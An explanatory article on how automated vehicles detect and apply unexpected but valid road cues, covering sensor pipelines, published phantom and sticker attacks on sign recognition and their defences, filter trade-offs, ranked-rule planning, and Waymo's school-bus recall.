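# Autonomous vehicles, unexpected but valid road cues, and the trade-off with beacons, machine-readable markings and digital maps

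## How an automated vehicle reads the road

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. It must avoid hitting things and follow instructions such as stop signs, traffic lights, lane arrows, cones and a police officer's raised hand. A cue is anything in the road scene that shows a driver what to do. Most cues mean the same thing every day. Some are unexpected but valid, such as a row of cones across a lane that was open yesterday or an officer waving traffic through a red light, and automated vehicles have considerable trouble with these. Engineers can try to make the vehicle better at working out what such a cue requires. They can also give it a detailed digital map, paint markings for cameras or install radio beacons. These aids remove some errors, but they add others and give an attacker more to tamper with.

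Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, was running driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November, California ordered the company off its freeways after encounters with construction zones, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

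### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary. This standard, from a professional body for engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can run a Level 2 feature on the freeway and a Level 4 feature while it parks itself.

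A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. The standard classes these features as driver support, because a human driver still watches the road and corrects mistakes. From Level 3 upwards the feature does the whole driving task, and the standard calls the hardware and software that can do this an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over within several seconds of a request. A Level 4 system needs nobody as long as it stays within certain conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Robotaxis with no one at the wheel are Level 4. This matters for cues because the driver of a Level 2 car that brakes for an irrelevant stop sign can press the accelerator, but a robotaxi has no driver to correct the mistake.

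The operational design domain of a Level 3 or 4 system is the places, weather, times of day and types of road its engineers designed it for. One of the standard's examples is a system that operates only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. But a works crew can close a lane overnight, and the standard leaves it to the automated driving system to determine when changed conditions call for a fallback. Excluding roadworks from the domain therefore protects people only if the software detects that the car has entered them.

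### One approach to a junction

A driverless car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) towards a junction with a stop sign. In the classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a chain of modules handles the approach, each passing its output to the next.

An automated vehicle first senses the road with cameras, which record colour and shape, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed by radio and copes better with poor visibility. It relies mainly on cameras to read signs and signals because, as Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, these objects are small and depend on colour and symbols. The other sensors mainly add geometry. Lidar can locate a signpost precisely but provides almost no information about what the sign means.

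Next, a detection model picks out the octagon in the image and attaches a label and a confidence score. It has to do so in time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, use a simple formula for the distance, in metres, that a car needs for a comfortable stop:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

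Here s is speed in km/h, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, the total is 25.84 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). So rain roughly doubles the distance at which the software must have detected a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on this scenario, mostly in simulation, and found that fog and low sun reduced performance the most and that performance fell with distance. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, so the results are a better guide to the general problem than to the performance of any company's fleet.

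Localisation runs alongside detection. The software matches sensor data to a stored map to work out where the car is, ideally to the lane. If the map includes the stop sign, the software has its location before the cameras detect it. Vassilev and colleagues note that the map may be out of date and that the position estimate may drift, which can produce a missed sign or a false one.

The prediction module then forecasts where other road users, such as a cyclist coming from the left, will be over the next several seconds. The planning module computes a path and speed that fit those forecasts, and the control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

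An instruction to stop becomes a constraint on the planner that speed must reach zero at the line. Before imposing that constraint, the system must detect the sign and establish that it applies to this car, in this lane, now. Zhao and colleagues say that signs, lights and painted rules depend more heavily on this kind of work than other road features do. The work includes matching a signal to a lane and tracking its state over time. Their survey counts cones and temporary barriers as part of the road only when they change its layout or its rules, and otherwise treats them as ordinary obstacles. Moving a cone a few metres can therefore change its category. No module in the classical list is dedicated to detecting that change.

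### Written rules and learned behaviour

In older systems, engineers wrote much of the planner by hand. Under one such rule, a car with a stop sign governing its lane might halt at the line, then go in order of arrival. Anyone can inspect a rule like this and add an exception to it. The weakness of these systems is in how the modules work together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the newer approach, explains that a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

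End-to-end driving joins the stages and trains them together around the final driving behaviour. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives two main training methods, imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded driving, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward. One imitation system maps a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. Such a system has no written rule to stop at stop signs, so if it stops at one, it does so because the drivers in its training data did.

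Deployed designs mix the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) for scenes that need more interpretation, and a separate safety check on the output. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' systems differ less than their reputations suggest. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's head of onboard software told reporters that relying on a single end-to-end system brings risks, since even the largest models "still hallucinate" and a car cannot retry after an error. He was talking about competitors, so his claim calls for some caution, though his point about retrying is hard to dispute.

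Both kinds of system can amount to a static rule set, with rules and priorities fixed in advance. The developer of a learned driver normally fixes the model's parameters before release, so however it learned to rank an officer's hand signal against a red light, that ranking stays in place until the next software update. A static rule set can include the rule that an officer outranks a light, but it can have difficulty with combinations that nobody wrote down and that the training data did not contain.

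Experts disagree about how well learned systems can generalise to such combinations. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting every odd case "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep arriving, whereas a sixteen-year-old just out of driving school can reason through an unfamiliar scene. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, expects end-to-end models to supply some of that reasoning. Neither offered test results. Vassilev and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that the only known remedy is to train on data representing every possible road condition, and that full coverage is out of reach. They also see signs that even the best systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well in ordinary conditions but fail sharply after a small, legitimate change.

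### Missed, misread and misapplied cues

If the car drives through the junction without stopping, there are three possible explanations. The software may have missed the sign because of fog or a parked lorry. It may have misread the sign, perhaps because a vandal had altered it. Or it may have read the sign correctly but wrongly concluded that the sign was meant for another lane.

Most problems with unexpected but valid instructions arise when an automated vehicle misapplies a cue. Applying a cue correctly takes three judgements. Applicability is whether a genuine cue governs this vehicle, in this lane, at this moment. Precedence is which of two conflicting cues prevails, as when an officer waves the car past a sign. Persistence is how long an instruction stays in force after the vehicle can no longer see its source. For example, a reduced speed limit at the start of roadworks still binds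 a car several hundred metres past the sign. A car can also wrongly obey a cue that does not apply, such as by braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard. This is an out-of-context cue, which has the correct form but does not apply where the camera detects it.

Better cameras and detectors reduce missed and misread signs. They do little to prevent misapplied ones and could lead to more of them, since a detector with longer range will also pick up more signs that belong to other roads. Olson made a similar distinction, telling Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with strange objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, and that the trickier cases involve human behaviour and need reasoning. Hard cases can also be common. Waymo's cars have had problems around school buses, which Tech Brew considers too common to be an edge case.

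A bystander can't tell the three failures apart without the vehicle's logs, which normally only the company and its regulators have. Published tests don't make up for the missing logs either. Zhao and colleagues find that current benchmarks are weak on how road elements relate to one another and on consistency over time.

### Stopping safely and asking for help

When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it has to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may pull over or stop in its lane, where it could block a fire engine.

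The other option is remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer a vehicle's questions without steering it. In an example from SAE International's standard, a car meets unannounced roadworks, a remote worker supplies a new path, and the automated driving system drives it. Remote driving, where a person at a distance does the steering or braking, is a separate category. Under the standard, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign is not a remote driver. The announcement is one more condition for the automated driving system to sense and interpret.

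Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared the company's remote assistance to phoning a friend. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to those abroad. The agents respond to requests from the vehicles rather than watching them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. Tesla told a US Senate inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, while Aurora wrote in its reply to the senator's office that its specialists can only advise. None of the seven companies in the inquiry would disclose how often its vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the vehicles' apparent skill with odd cues comes from the software.

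Requests for help and precautionary stops normally begin when the software detects a difficulty, so a system that confidently misapplies a cue will normally do neither. The remote worker who answers a request can also be wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### From guided roads to equipped cars

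Early automated vehicles did not need to read signs, because equipment in the road guided them. In 1957 the American electronics company RCA and the state of Nebraska demonstrated a system that used detector circuits under a short strip of highway. In the 1960s a British government laboratory ran a driverless Citroën along magnetic cables in a test track. Other projects used roadside equipment to advise human drivers. In the American Electronic Route Guidance System, the driver entered a code for the destination, and equipment at junctions sent back directions. Japan ran a similar radio-based programme from 1973 to 1979.

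A buried cable guides cars only on the road it lies in, and researchers were already moving the equipment into the car. A Japanese laboratory built a semi-autonomous car in 1977, Carnegie Mellon University began its Navlab vehicles in 1984, and in the 1990s a German team's converted Mercedes drove long distances in heavy traffic by analysing camera images. The United States tried guided roads on a large scale once more, allocating $650 million to automated highway research in 1991. The programme's 1997 demonstration near San Diego included cars that steered by magnets in the road surface. The desert races held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2004 and 2005 rewarded vehicles that carried their own sensors, and Google began its self-driving car project in 2009.

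Automated vehicles still get help from outside the car, though, and it now takes three main forms. One is the high-definition map, a lane-level record of the road, its signs and its signals that is stored in the car. It can establish in advance which lane a sign governs, which is hard to tell from a camera image at speed. The map won't show cones that a crew put out this morning unless someone has updated it.

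Markings and signs made for machines keep the information on the road itself. They range from lane lines with stronger contrast, which also help human drivers, to coded patterns that only a sensor can decode. Because they are placed where the instruction applies, a crew can move them when the roadworks move. But they wear out and get dirty, and people can easily copy or cover them.

V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", is the closest successor to the instrumented junction. It is radio communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, other vehicles or road users. A roadside unit is a fixed transmitter that sends radio messages to passing cars. It can broadcast the state of a traffic light or the closure of a lane, and the message arrives through fog and around corners, where cameras would not help. Only cars with a receiver get the message, and their software must then establish who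 sent it.

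## Signs that look valid but do not apply

Applicability is whether a genuine sign governs this car here and now. It is easy to confuse with legibility, which is whether the sensors can make out what the sign shows, and authenticity, which is whether the sign is a real one from whoever is responsible for the road, rather than a picture or a forgery.

A detector's confidence score does not show whether a sign applies to the vehicle. A high score means that the object closely resembles the stop signs in the training data, and a stop sign meant for the next road resembles them just as closely.

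### Hard cases

A stop sign printed on a billboard is legible, but it is only a picture of a sign. Because it is not an authentic sign, there is no need to ask which lane it governs. Software that looks for tampering would find none, because nobody has forged or damaged anything.

Stop signs on a lorry delivering them to a road crew are authentic, but they do not apply to drivers until the crew puts them up. A car should not ignore every sign carried by a vehicle, however, because drivers must obey the stop sign that a school bus extends on a folding arm.

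A road worker's stop paddle has no post, fixed position or entry in any map. It governs a lane only while the worker holds it up to that lane. The worker may then turn it round to show "slow" on the other side, or leave it leaning against a fence, but the "stop" face looks the same whether or not it applies.

A sign for a parallel road is authentic, legible and in force, but it applies only to drivers on that road. To recognize this, the software needs to know where the lanes run and which of them the sign stands beside, because a closer look at the sign won't show which road it applies to.

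Electronic screens are hard to interpret because both road operators and advertisers use them. A motorway operator may post a speed limit on a panel above a lane, and an advertiser may show a stop sign on a digital billboard. Both are lit pixels on a flat surface to a camera, but they differ in who runs the screen and where it hangs.

In each of these cases, an image cropped tightly around the sign would look much the same whether or not the sign applied. Telling the difference requires information from outside the crop, in the billboard's frame, the worker's posture or the layout of the lanes.

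### The Tesla and the billboard

In April 2021 Andy Weedman wrote on Twitter that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on one stretch of road while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. After a few drives he noticed a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and carried a large picture of a stop sign. According to Futurism, a follow-up video shows the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road.

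Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* gave the car some credit, since recognising a stop sign on an unlit billboard is difficult. Weedman's car identified the pictured sign correctly but then wrongly treated it as applying to the road, an error almost no human driver would have made. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) mentions two other cases in which Teslas misidentified the object itself, one taking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the other taking the moon for a yellow traffic light.

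Jalopnik also noted that Tesla could probably train its software to ignore stop signs on billboards, but that the software might then ignore a real stop sign that appears, from the car's position, to be part of a billboard behind it.

Tesla has updated its software many times since, so one owner's video of an old version is weak evidence of how its cars would behave at that billboard today. Newer cars have been tested in other ways. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of altered signs on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of specially designed posters on cars from two leading brands. Both teams checked which signs the cars displayed to their drivers.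 Neither study shows how often current cars brake for ordinary advertisements, or what a robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map would do.

### Projected and briefly displayed signs

Researchers had been producing similar errors on purpose for about two years before Weedman's video. They used what they call phantoms, which are flat images of signs, people or cars that a driver-assistance system treats as real.

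*MobilBye* (2019) describes a test in which researchers used a drone to project a speed-limit sign as a car drove through a city. The car had a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake. The device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. The researchers also projected limits that no road authority uses. The device showed nothing for 27, 43 or 200, but it showed 60 for a sign reading 69, and 110 for signs reading 180 and 190. Its software apparently changed some readings to match a list of ordinary limits, which doesn't help when the projected limit is ordinary but wrong for the street.

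A team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel then tested how briefly a phantom image could appear and still fool a driver-assistance system. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, a post from October 2020, reports that images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled a Tesla Model X and images lasting an eighth of a second fooled a Mobileye device. On a closed road, the researchers drove the Tesla towards a television screen that stood in for a digital billboard. When a stop sign appeared in a corner of an advertisement for half a second, the car stopped in the middle of the road. In another test, the car slowed from 18 mph to 14 mph for a projected image of a pedestrian. The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors didn't prevent the braking.

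The researchers attributed this to training data that contained real signs and people but no projections labelled as fake. A detector trained this way learns to match shapes, edges and colours, but its training does not reward it for recognising that a stop sign is inside a hamburger advertisement.

Nassi and colleagues tested this explanation more directly, again with a Mobileye 630 PRO. The device recognised signs projected in the wrong colours and signs projected on to the leaves of a tree. The researchers then changed one of the winning numbers on a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and fixed the advertisement to the back of a car, as if it were on a bus. The device reported a 30 km/h limit to the driver of the car behind. It also reported a limit of 50, a number that was already in the original advertisement, so an unaltered lottery advertisement could have produced the same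 false reading.

These tests covered one add-on device from several years ago, on closed roads at low speed. Newer systems may do better, but the basic method is still in use. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test in which a projector cast false lane lines onto a track. The study contrasts phantoms with attacks that alter pixels so slightly that people don't notice. A phantom is a plausible feature that anyone can see, and it works because the model does what its developers trained it to do.

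### Four small models in place of one

The Ben-Gurion team also built a defence, which it named GhostBusters. When a detector reports a sign, GhostBusters crops that part of the camera image and passes it to four small neural networks. Each network receives different information:

| Network | What it receives | What should give a phantom away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel in the sign | A projection emits more light than a real sign reflects |
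| Context | The surroundings, with the sign itself masked out | The position is an unlikely one for a sign, such as the sky |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves show through the sign's face |
| Depth | Apparent movement between video frames | The sign and its background move together, as on a flat wall |

A fifth network combines the four results and decides whether the sign is real. Using separate networks keeps the system from relying on a single clue. One large network trained on the same images might learn little except that phantoms are bright, and dimming the projector would then defeat it.

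The team collected images of real signs by driving through city streets at night, and images of phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. It set aside 5,108 images for testing. With the threshold set to reject no real signs, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign. Phantoms had fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. When the team placed GhostBusters behind these detectors, the phantoms' average success rate fell below 1%.

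The zero rejection rate for genuine signs should be read cautiously because the researchers chose the threshold that produced it, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate after an error-free test at three divided by the number of trials. Even if all 5,108 images had shown genuine signs, which they did not, the test could not have ruled out a rejection rate of 0.06%. Cars pass so many signs that even this rate could matter.

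GhostBusters separates physical signs from images of signs, so it too does not determine whether a sign applies to the vehicle. A genuine stop sign for a parallel road should pass all four checks, because it is a real object on a post, in a sensible place and in normal light. A printed billboard is harder to classify. It gives off no light of its own and has a smooth surface, so the result would depend mostly on the context and depth networks. An official electronic speed limit might fail the light check unless the training data included such panels.

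### Altered signs and misplaced ones

Much of the research on fooling sign recognition concerns altered or forged signs, which are a different problem from a genuine sign in the wrong place. Stickers on a real stop sign can make a detector miss it, and a detector can label a printed pattern as a sign when most people would not. In both cases the software misreads what is there. With Weedman's billboard, the software and a human driver would both recognize a picture of a stop sign, but they would respond to it differently.

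Ma and colleagues used an image generator to produce printed posters that resemble street art or logos. Detectors labelled the posters as traffic signs in 83.3% of video frames across different distances, angles and light. On the two commercial cars the rate was 97%. When the researchers showed images to 121 people, 21% thought the posters contained a real sign, compared with 90% for ordinary signs.

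Ma and colleagues also found that people and detectors disagree because people depend mostly on the text, and detectors more on shape and colour. When the word "STOP" was removed from generated images, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, while the detector found one in 82% of cases. The researchers therefore suggest training detectors to rely more on text. That may well help against their posters, but it would not help with a billboard showing a faithful picture of a stop sign, since the picture includes the word.

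A system that always knew which lane each sign governs could still fail to detect a stop sign covered in stickers.

### False signs that outlast their appearance

Wang and colleagues found that a car can act on a sign that is no longer in view. They were testing whether published attacks on sign recognition work on real cars. The attacks they tested used stickers to hide genuine signs from detectors. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against systems the attacks were not designed for. On the four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed completely, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The other two succeeded on every attempt, both against the same car's stop-sign detection.

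To find out why so many failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. These cars stored the sign with its location and cleared the record only after passing that place, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. This design is sensible because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign during the approach, and the car still has to stop.

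The memory makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that a trick works in any one stretch with probability x. Someone hiding a real sign has to succeed in every stretch, whereas someone showing a false one needs to succeed only once:

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

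If x is 50% and there are five stretches, the chance of hiding the sign is about 3% and the chance of planting one is about 97%. The formulas overstate this gap because they treat the stretches as independent, whereas the same poster in the same light will tend to succeed or fail throughout the approach. The tests were also small, with three runs for each setup, and took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather.

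The second formula also applies to ordinary out-of-context signs, with no attacker involved. If software has a 10% chance of mistaking a billboard for a live instruction in any one stretch, the chance of at least one mistake over five stretches is about 41%, and one mistake is enough to mislead a car with this kind of memory. Such a car could also keep obeying a stop sign that flashes up in a digital advertisement after the advertisement has changed.

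A longer memory therefore helps a vehicle retain a valid sign after losing sight of it, but also prolongs a wrong decision about an invalid one. Requiring several detections before storing a sign would reduce the number of signs stored by mistake, but it would take up time on the approach and do little about a printed billboard that is in view the whole way.

### Sorting signs by relevance

Some recent work tests whether a model can tell where a sign applies separately from whether it can recognize the sign. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a set of tests for models that take both images and text, includes one called Lane-Sign Relation, in which the model must say which lane a given sign belongs to.

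The most detailed figures come from *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm. It describes a system that combines cameras with lidar and adds four labels to each sign it detects: how much of the sign is covered by something else, whether it is readable, whether it is embedded and whether it is relevant. The "embedded" and "relevant" labels are easy to misunderstand.

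"Embedded" means that a sign is physically part of a larger sign, such as a speed-limit disc on an information board. The software checks that the smaller sign's outline is inside the larger one, that the two are close together in three dimensions and that they face the same way. The label was correct for 99% of the signs that received it, and the software found 99% of the signs that should have had it. These results are excellent, but they only measure how well the software matches a sign to its parent sign, and are no evidence that the system can recognise a stop sign in an advertisement.

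The term "relevant" comes much closer to meaning that a sign applies to the car. The software discards signs that are too far from the drivable area, more than 100 metres ahead or facing away from the car. At 108 km/h, a car has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres ahead. A final classifier is meant to check whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's path.

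The published test of relevance compares two geometric rules. The first counts a sign as relevant if it is within 5 metres of a lane. The second also requires the sign to be inside an area drawn from the lanes. The second rule classified 76% of signs correctly, compared with 71% for the first. It missed 11% of the relevant signs, and 36% of the signs it marked as relevant did not apply to the car.

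These percentages imply that only about a third to two-fifths of the signs in the test set were relevant. Most signs that a long-range system detects are therefore meant for other road users, and software that obeyed every sign it could read would be unusable.

Lazar and colleagues give more prominence to the object miss ratio, the share of signs confirmed by human checkers that the system failed to detect. It was 0.49% across 221,068 driving sequences from more than 2,500 hours on the road, with 0.32% in towns and 1.16% on highways. The researchers acknowledge that the night figure of 0.17% may be too low, because people also have trouble confirming distant signs in the dark.

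The ratio doesn't count false detections, so a system could score a perfect 0% even if it mistook billboards for stop signs. It also doesn't measure whether the software read signs correctly or judged their relevance correctly. In a separate test on difficult scenes, the system found 74% of signs, and 71% of its detections were real signs. The two tests used different data and counting methods, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the harder test gives a less favorable picture than the headline ratio.

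A planner must obey the signs that apply as well as identify them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in simulation on rules from 34 types of sign, counting a run as successful if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs, but they had no explicit information about the rules. One model went from 5.9% to 72.3% after the researchers gave it the signs as input and trained it on examples of compliant driving. The benchmark places every sign where it belongs and leaves out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, so it does not penalise a planner for obeying every sign it sees.

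### What a filter costs

In an invented example, a fleet of cars detects 10,000 stop-sign shapes. Of these, 9,950 are signs that the cars must obey, and 50 are on billboards, lorries or other roads. Without a filter, the cars make 50 false stops. A developer adds a context filter that rejects 90% of the shapes that don't apply and wrongly rejects only 0.5% of the genuine signs.

The filter prevents 45 of the 50 false stops, but it also rejects 0.5% of the 9,950 stop signs that apply, so about 50 of them are missed. More than half of the signs it rejects are therefore ones that apply. Signs that apply outnumber those that don't by 199 to 1, so even a very low error rate on them produces many errors.

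Changing the assumptions changes the verdict:

| Invented case, per 10,000 shapes | False stops | Missed signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 do not apply, no filter | 50 | 0 |
| 50 do not apply, filter rejects 0.5% of genuine signs | 5 | 50 |
| 50 do not apply, filter rejects 0.05% of genuine signs | 5 | 5 |
| 500 do not apply, filter rejects 0.5% of genuine signs | 50 | 48 |

In the last case the filter prevents 450 false stops for 48 missed signs, which might be a good bargain. More generally, a filter reduces total harm only if

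p × r × F > (1 − p) × e × M

where p is the share of shapes that don't apply, r is the share of those that the filter rejects, e is the share of genuine signs that it wrongly rejects, F is the harm of a false stop and M is the harm of a missed sign. If the two harms were equal, the filter in the example would need e below about 0.45% to be worth having. If running a stop sign were ten times as harmful as stopping for no reason, it would need e below about 0.045%. The test of GhostBusters was too small to establish a rate that low.

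The filters that have been tested fall far short of this standard. If a filter discarded genuine stop signs as often as Lazar and colleagues' stricter geometric rule discarded relevant signs, it would miss nearly 1,100 of the 9,950. The comparison is rough, because their test covered signs of all kinds. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested existing defences against their posters. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

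Both kinds of harm vary. An unexpected stop on a fast road risks a collision from behind, while the same stop on an empty street may only annoy a passenger. A developer could therefore set the threshold by location, so that the filter rejects stop signs much more readily on freeways, where there are normally none. But a road worker may be holding a stop paddle there, and the filter would be most likely to reject the sign where it was least expected and most needed. Checking the sign against a stored map has the same weakness, since the map won't include a paddle that someone picked up five minutes ago.

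## Genuine cues that override the ordinary rules

A car should ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard because it isn't a genuine traffic sign. When a police officer holds up a hand at a green light, both signals are genuine and apply to the car, so the software has to work out that the officer's signal overrides the light.

When an officer raises a hand to stop traffic at a green light, the car has to decide which cue takes precedence. If a bus then drives between the car and the officer, only the green light is in view. A car that ranks officers above lights will still go wrong unless it remembers the raised hand and knows that the signal still applies. How long the signal applies is a question of persistence.

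### The order in law

Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, drivers must follow signs, traffic lights and road markings even where these contradict the general traffic rules. Traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority, such as a stop sign at the same junction. The instructions of an authorised official directing traffic take precedence over everything else.

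The United States is not a party to the convention, and its states write their own traffic codes, but the result is similar. Section 21462 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. It also allows drivers to disobey the signal to avoid a collision or in another emergency.

The law has fewer rules on how long an instruction lasts. Under the convention, an officer who stops traffic by holding out an arm may then lower it without releasing anyone. In Texas, a driver who has stopped for a school bus may go once the bus moves off, its driver signals the car to proceed, or the bus turns off its stop signals. In each case a particular event ends the instruction, and losing sight of the officer or the bus does not.

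Ranking cues by type does not resolve every conflict. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, defines traffic control devices to include signs, signals, markings, the signs on school buses and "channelization devices", a category that includes cones. A row of cones across a painted lane therefore puts two devices of the same class in conflict. Human drivers follow the cones because they infer that a crew put them there after the lane was painted. Software needs an equivalent of that inference, whether an engineer writes it or a model learns it.

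The order also doesn't establish who counts as an officer. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan asks what happens if the person who waves a robotaxi through a red light is not a police officer.

### A ranking that software can use

Andrea Censi and colleagues turned the idea of ranked rules into mathematics in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule, in their scheme, is a function r that gives each possible trajectory x a score r(x) for how badly it breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if the following holds:

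for every rule r with r(y) < r(x), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, y may do better than x on a rule only if x does better than y on a more important one. When the rules are ranked in a single list, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ.

Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus whose stop signals will stay on for another 20 seconds, and the software classifies the car as blocking the bus. The car can stay put or move off after 5 seconds. The scores below are invented.

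| Rule, most important first | Stay stopped | Move off after 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Do not drive past a school bus showing its stop signals (metres driven) | 0 | 30 |
| Do not obstruct a priority vehicle (seconds) | 20 | 5 |
| Make progress (seconds lost) | 20 | 5 |

Neither trajectory involves a collision, so the second rule determines the choice and the car stays. If an engineer swaps the second and third rules, the car moves off, even though the scores are the same. The cameras and the detector could be working perfectly in both cases.

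Many planners add up weighted penalties instead. If passing the bus added 10 points and each second of obstruction added one, staying would total 20 points and moving off 15, so the car would go. A bigger penalty for passing the bus only lengthens the wait needed to justify it, whereas in the ranked version no wait is long enough. However, ranking also means that a tiny breach of a high rule outweighs an enormous breach of a lower one, unless the designer builds a tolerance into the score.

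Censi and colleagues also let designers leave two rules unranked. If one trajectory does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the rulebook ranks neither trajectory above the other, and the designer can see that the priority is undecided. In a planner that learned its priorities from recorded driving, a missing priority would be hard to find before a car encountered the situation on the road.

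### Waymo's cars and school buses

The best public evidence of how deployed cars get precedence and persistence wrong comes from Waymo's recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with the federal regulator, and that report is the company's own account, not a government finding. In the US, a recall can be a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be obstructing that bus or another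 priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed".

Waymo wrote that the fault in how its cars responded to school buses appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions made it treat the car as being in the way when it met a school bus. The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and went on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

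The car misjudged which cue took precedence, a reading the filing strongly supports. Waymo described the remedy as software that no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying put for a school bus showing its stop signals. The fault was not one of persistence, because the bus was still there with its signals on and the car didn't need to remember anything.

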